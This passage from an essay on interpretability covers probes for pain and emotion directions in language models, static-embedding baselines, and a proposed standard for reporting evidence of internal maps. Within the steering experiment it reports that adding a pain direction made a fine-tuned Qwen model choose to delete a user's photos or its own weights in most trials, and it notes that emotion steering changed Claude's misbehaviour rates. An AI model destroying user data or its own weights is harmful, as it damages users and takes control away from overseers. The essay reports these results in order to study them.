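Researchers have also used probes to argue that language models represent feelings. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 about other things, including frightening and unpleasant ones. All 200 ended with "I feel:". In each of 25 open models, they subtracted the average activation for the other sentences from the average for the painful ones, then scored each sentence by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction.

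The usual measure of such a separation is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen painful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On held-out sentences, the language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static embeddings, averaging the vectors of each sentence's words, and got between 0.85 and 0.88. The language models also separated pain from intense positive experiences in every case, but the static embeddings did much worse at this (0.66 to 0.71).

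Barenholtz found something similar for emotions. Researchers at Anthropic had identified directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and picked the right one of the 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by chance. Stories that never name an emotion still contain words associated with it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a desperate man faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, so the emotion can be inferred from the vocabulary.

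Tagliabue and colleagues replied in October 2026 with tests that static embeddings fail. In conversations, the pain direction was 1.03 standard deviations more active when a user attacked the model than when the user was suffering. With four kinds of static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" roughly halved the direction's rise above neutral conversations, although the words are nearly the same. The language models therefore track who is attacking whom, which an average of word vectors can hardly do. But a model could track this without being in anything like pain.

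Barenholtz's baseline does not address the causal evidence. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B and asked the model to press one of two buttons. The table shows the share of trials in which the model chose the harmful button.

| Choice | No change | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
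| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Comparing pain with fear and sadness gives stronger evidence than comparing it only with random directions, because those emotions are closely related to pain. But the model did not behave as if it wanted relief. It pressed a button that promised to relieve its pain 56% of the time with the pain direction, compared with 86% without it. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts.

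The effect also depended on the strength of the added pain direction. At half the strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. Without the added direction, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials that followed abusive conversations, even though such conversations activate the pain direction. The experiment is good evidence that adding the direction can change behaviour, but weak evidence that the direction normally influences it.

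According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), strengthening or weakening the emotion directions in Claude also changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that these directions alter the output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals.

### The view that only performance matters

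One could reject this whole inquiry on the grounds that a driver who gets correct directions from a model has no reason to care whether it has a map, just as people trust taxi drivers without examining their brains. Behavioural tests also require fewer resources, and they work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls them essential for fast development and for deciding which behaviours deserve closer study.

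This view is right when the test cases resemble the cases the system will be used on. If a model had a 1% chance of failing on each question, it would answer 300 independent questions without a mistake only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. A perfect score on 300 questions is therefore good evidence that the failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. But it is no evidence about other kinds of questions, such as the company's questions about border towns. The taxi network that learned from shortest routes made only legal moves in ordinary tests but failed on detours.

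Even an evaluator who cares only about performance has a reason to learn how a system produces its answers, because knowing this helps to predict performance on future cases. Learning it doesn't always require looking inside the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from some of their decisions, then used those beliefs to predict decisions in new wordings and subject areas. The predictions were significantly less accurate for less capable models. The evaluator can use such results, or results from a probe, to decide which cases to test next.

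### A reporting standard

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to the result for static embeddings on the same items, and describe both the size and the kind of any advantage. A claim that a model has a usable map needs more than that. It should come with five results:

1. The score of static embeddings, because word statistics alone can place cities fairly well. Researchers should try more than one kind of probe on both. When Garg and Shani replaced a linear probe with a nonlinear one, the score of simple word counts on spatial relations fell from 0.359 to 0.218, so a more flexible probe can make the baseline look weaker than it is.
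2. Within-group ordering, because a model that knows only countries can get a nearly perfect R². Researchers should also measure it after removing country averages from the activations, since an ordinary probe can miss much of the local order.
3. Accuracy on matched items, given separately for those where the region misleads and those where it helps. An average would hide the difference. With 200 independent items of each kind and accuracies of 80% and 90%, the difference of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7.
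4. The effect of an intervention, because a model may not use what a probe can read. Researchers should state in advance which answers should change and compare the result with changes to related properties.
5. Performance on a new kind of task that needs the same information, because a model may use a position in one kind of question and ignore it in another.

A failed intervention needs to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that separates text from images and measured the effect on text-only tasks. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a navigation task and rose by 5.6 on a logic task. In a larger, 30-billion-parameter version, they tried 19 combinations of layers and strengths without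 success. When they estimated the direction again from real images, removing it harmed navigation far more than logic. If they had stopped after the first attempts, they would have wrongly concluded that the larger model didn't use this information.

Several evaluations from 2026 combine evidence from inside a model with evidence from its behaviour, but none of those described here reports all five results. Zhang and colleagues combine probes, interventions and a range of spatial tasks, but do not test whether a model can order places within a country. Liao and colleagues check whether answers depend on the picture, which serves much the same purpose for images as matched items would for maps. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* tests whether several spatial tasks share the same internal features, but uses no real geography.

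Outsiders can't produce the second and fourth results for a commercial model whose activations aren't public. They can still write matched items and new tasks, and check whether static embeddings predict which questions the model gets wrong. The delivery company could start with a few hundred pairs of towns on either side of the Nevada border.
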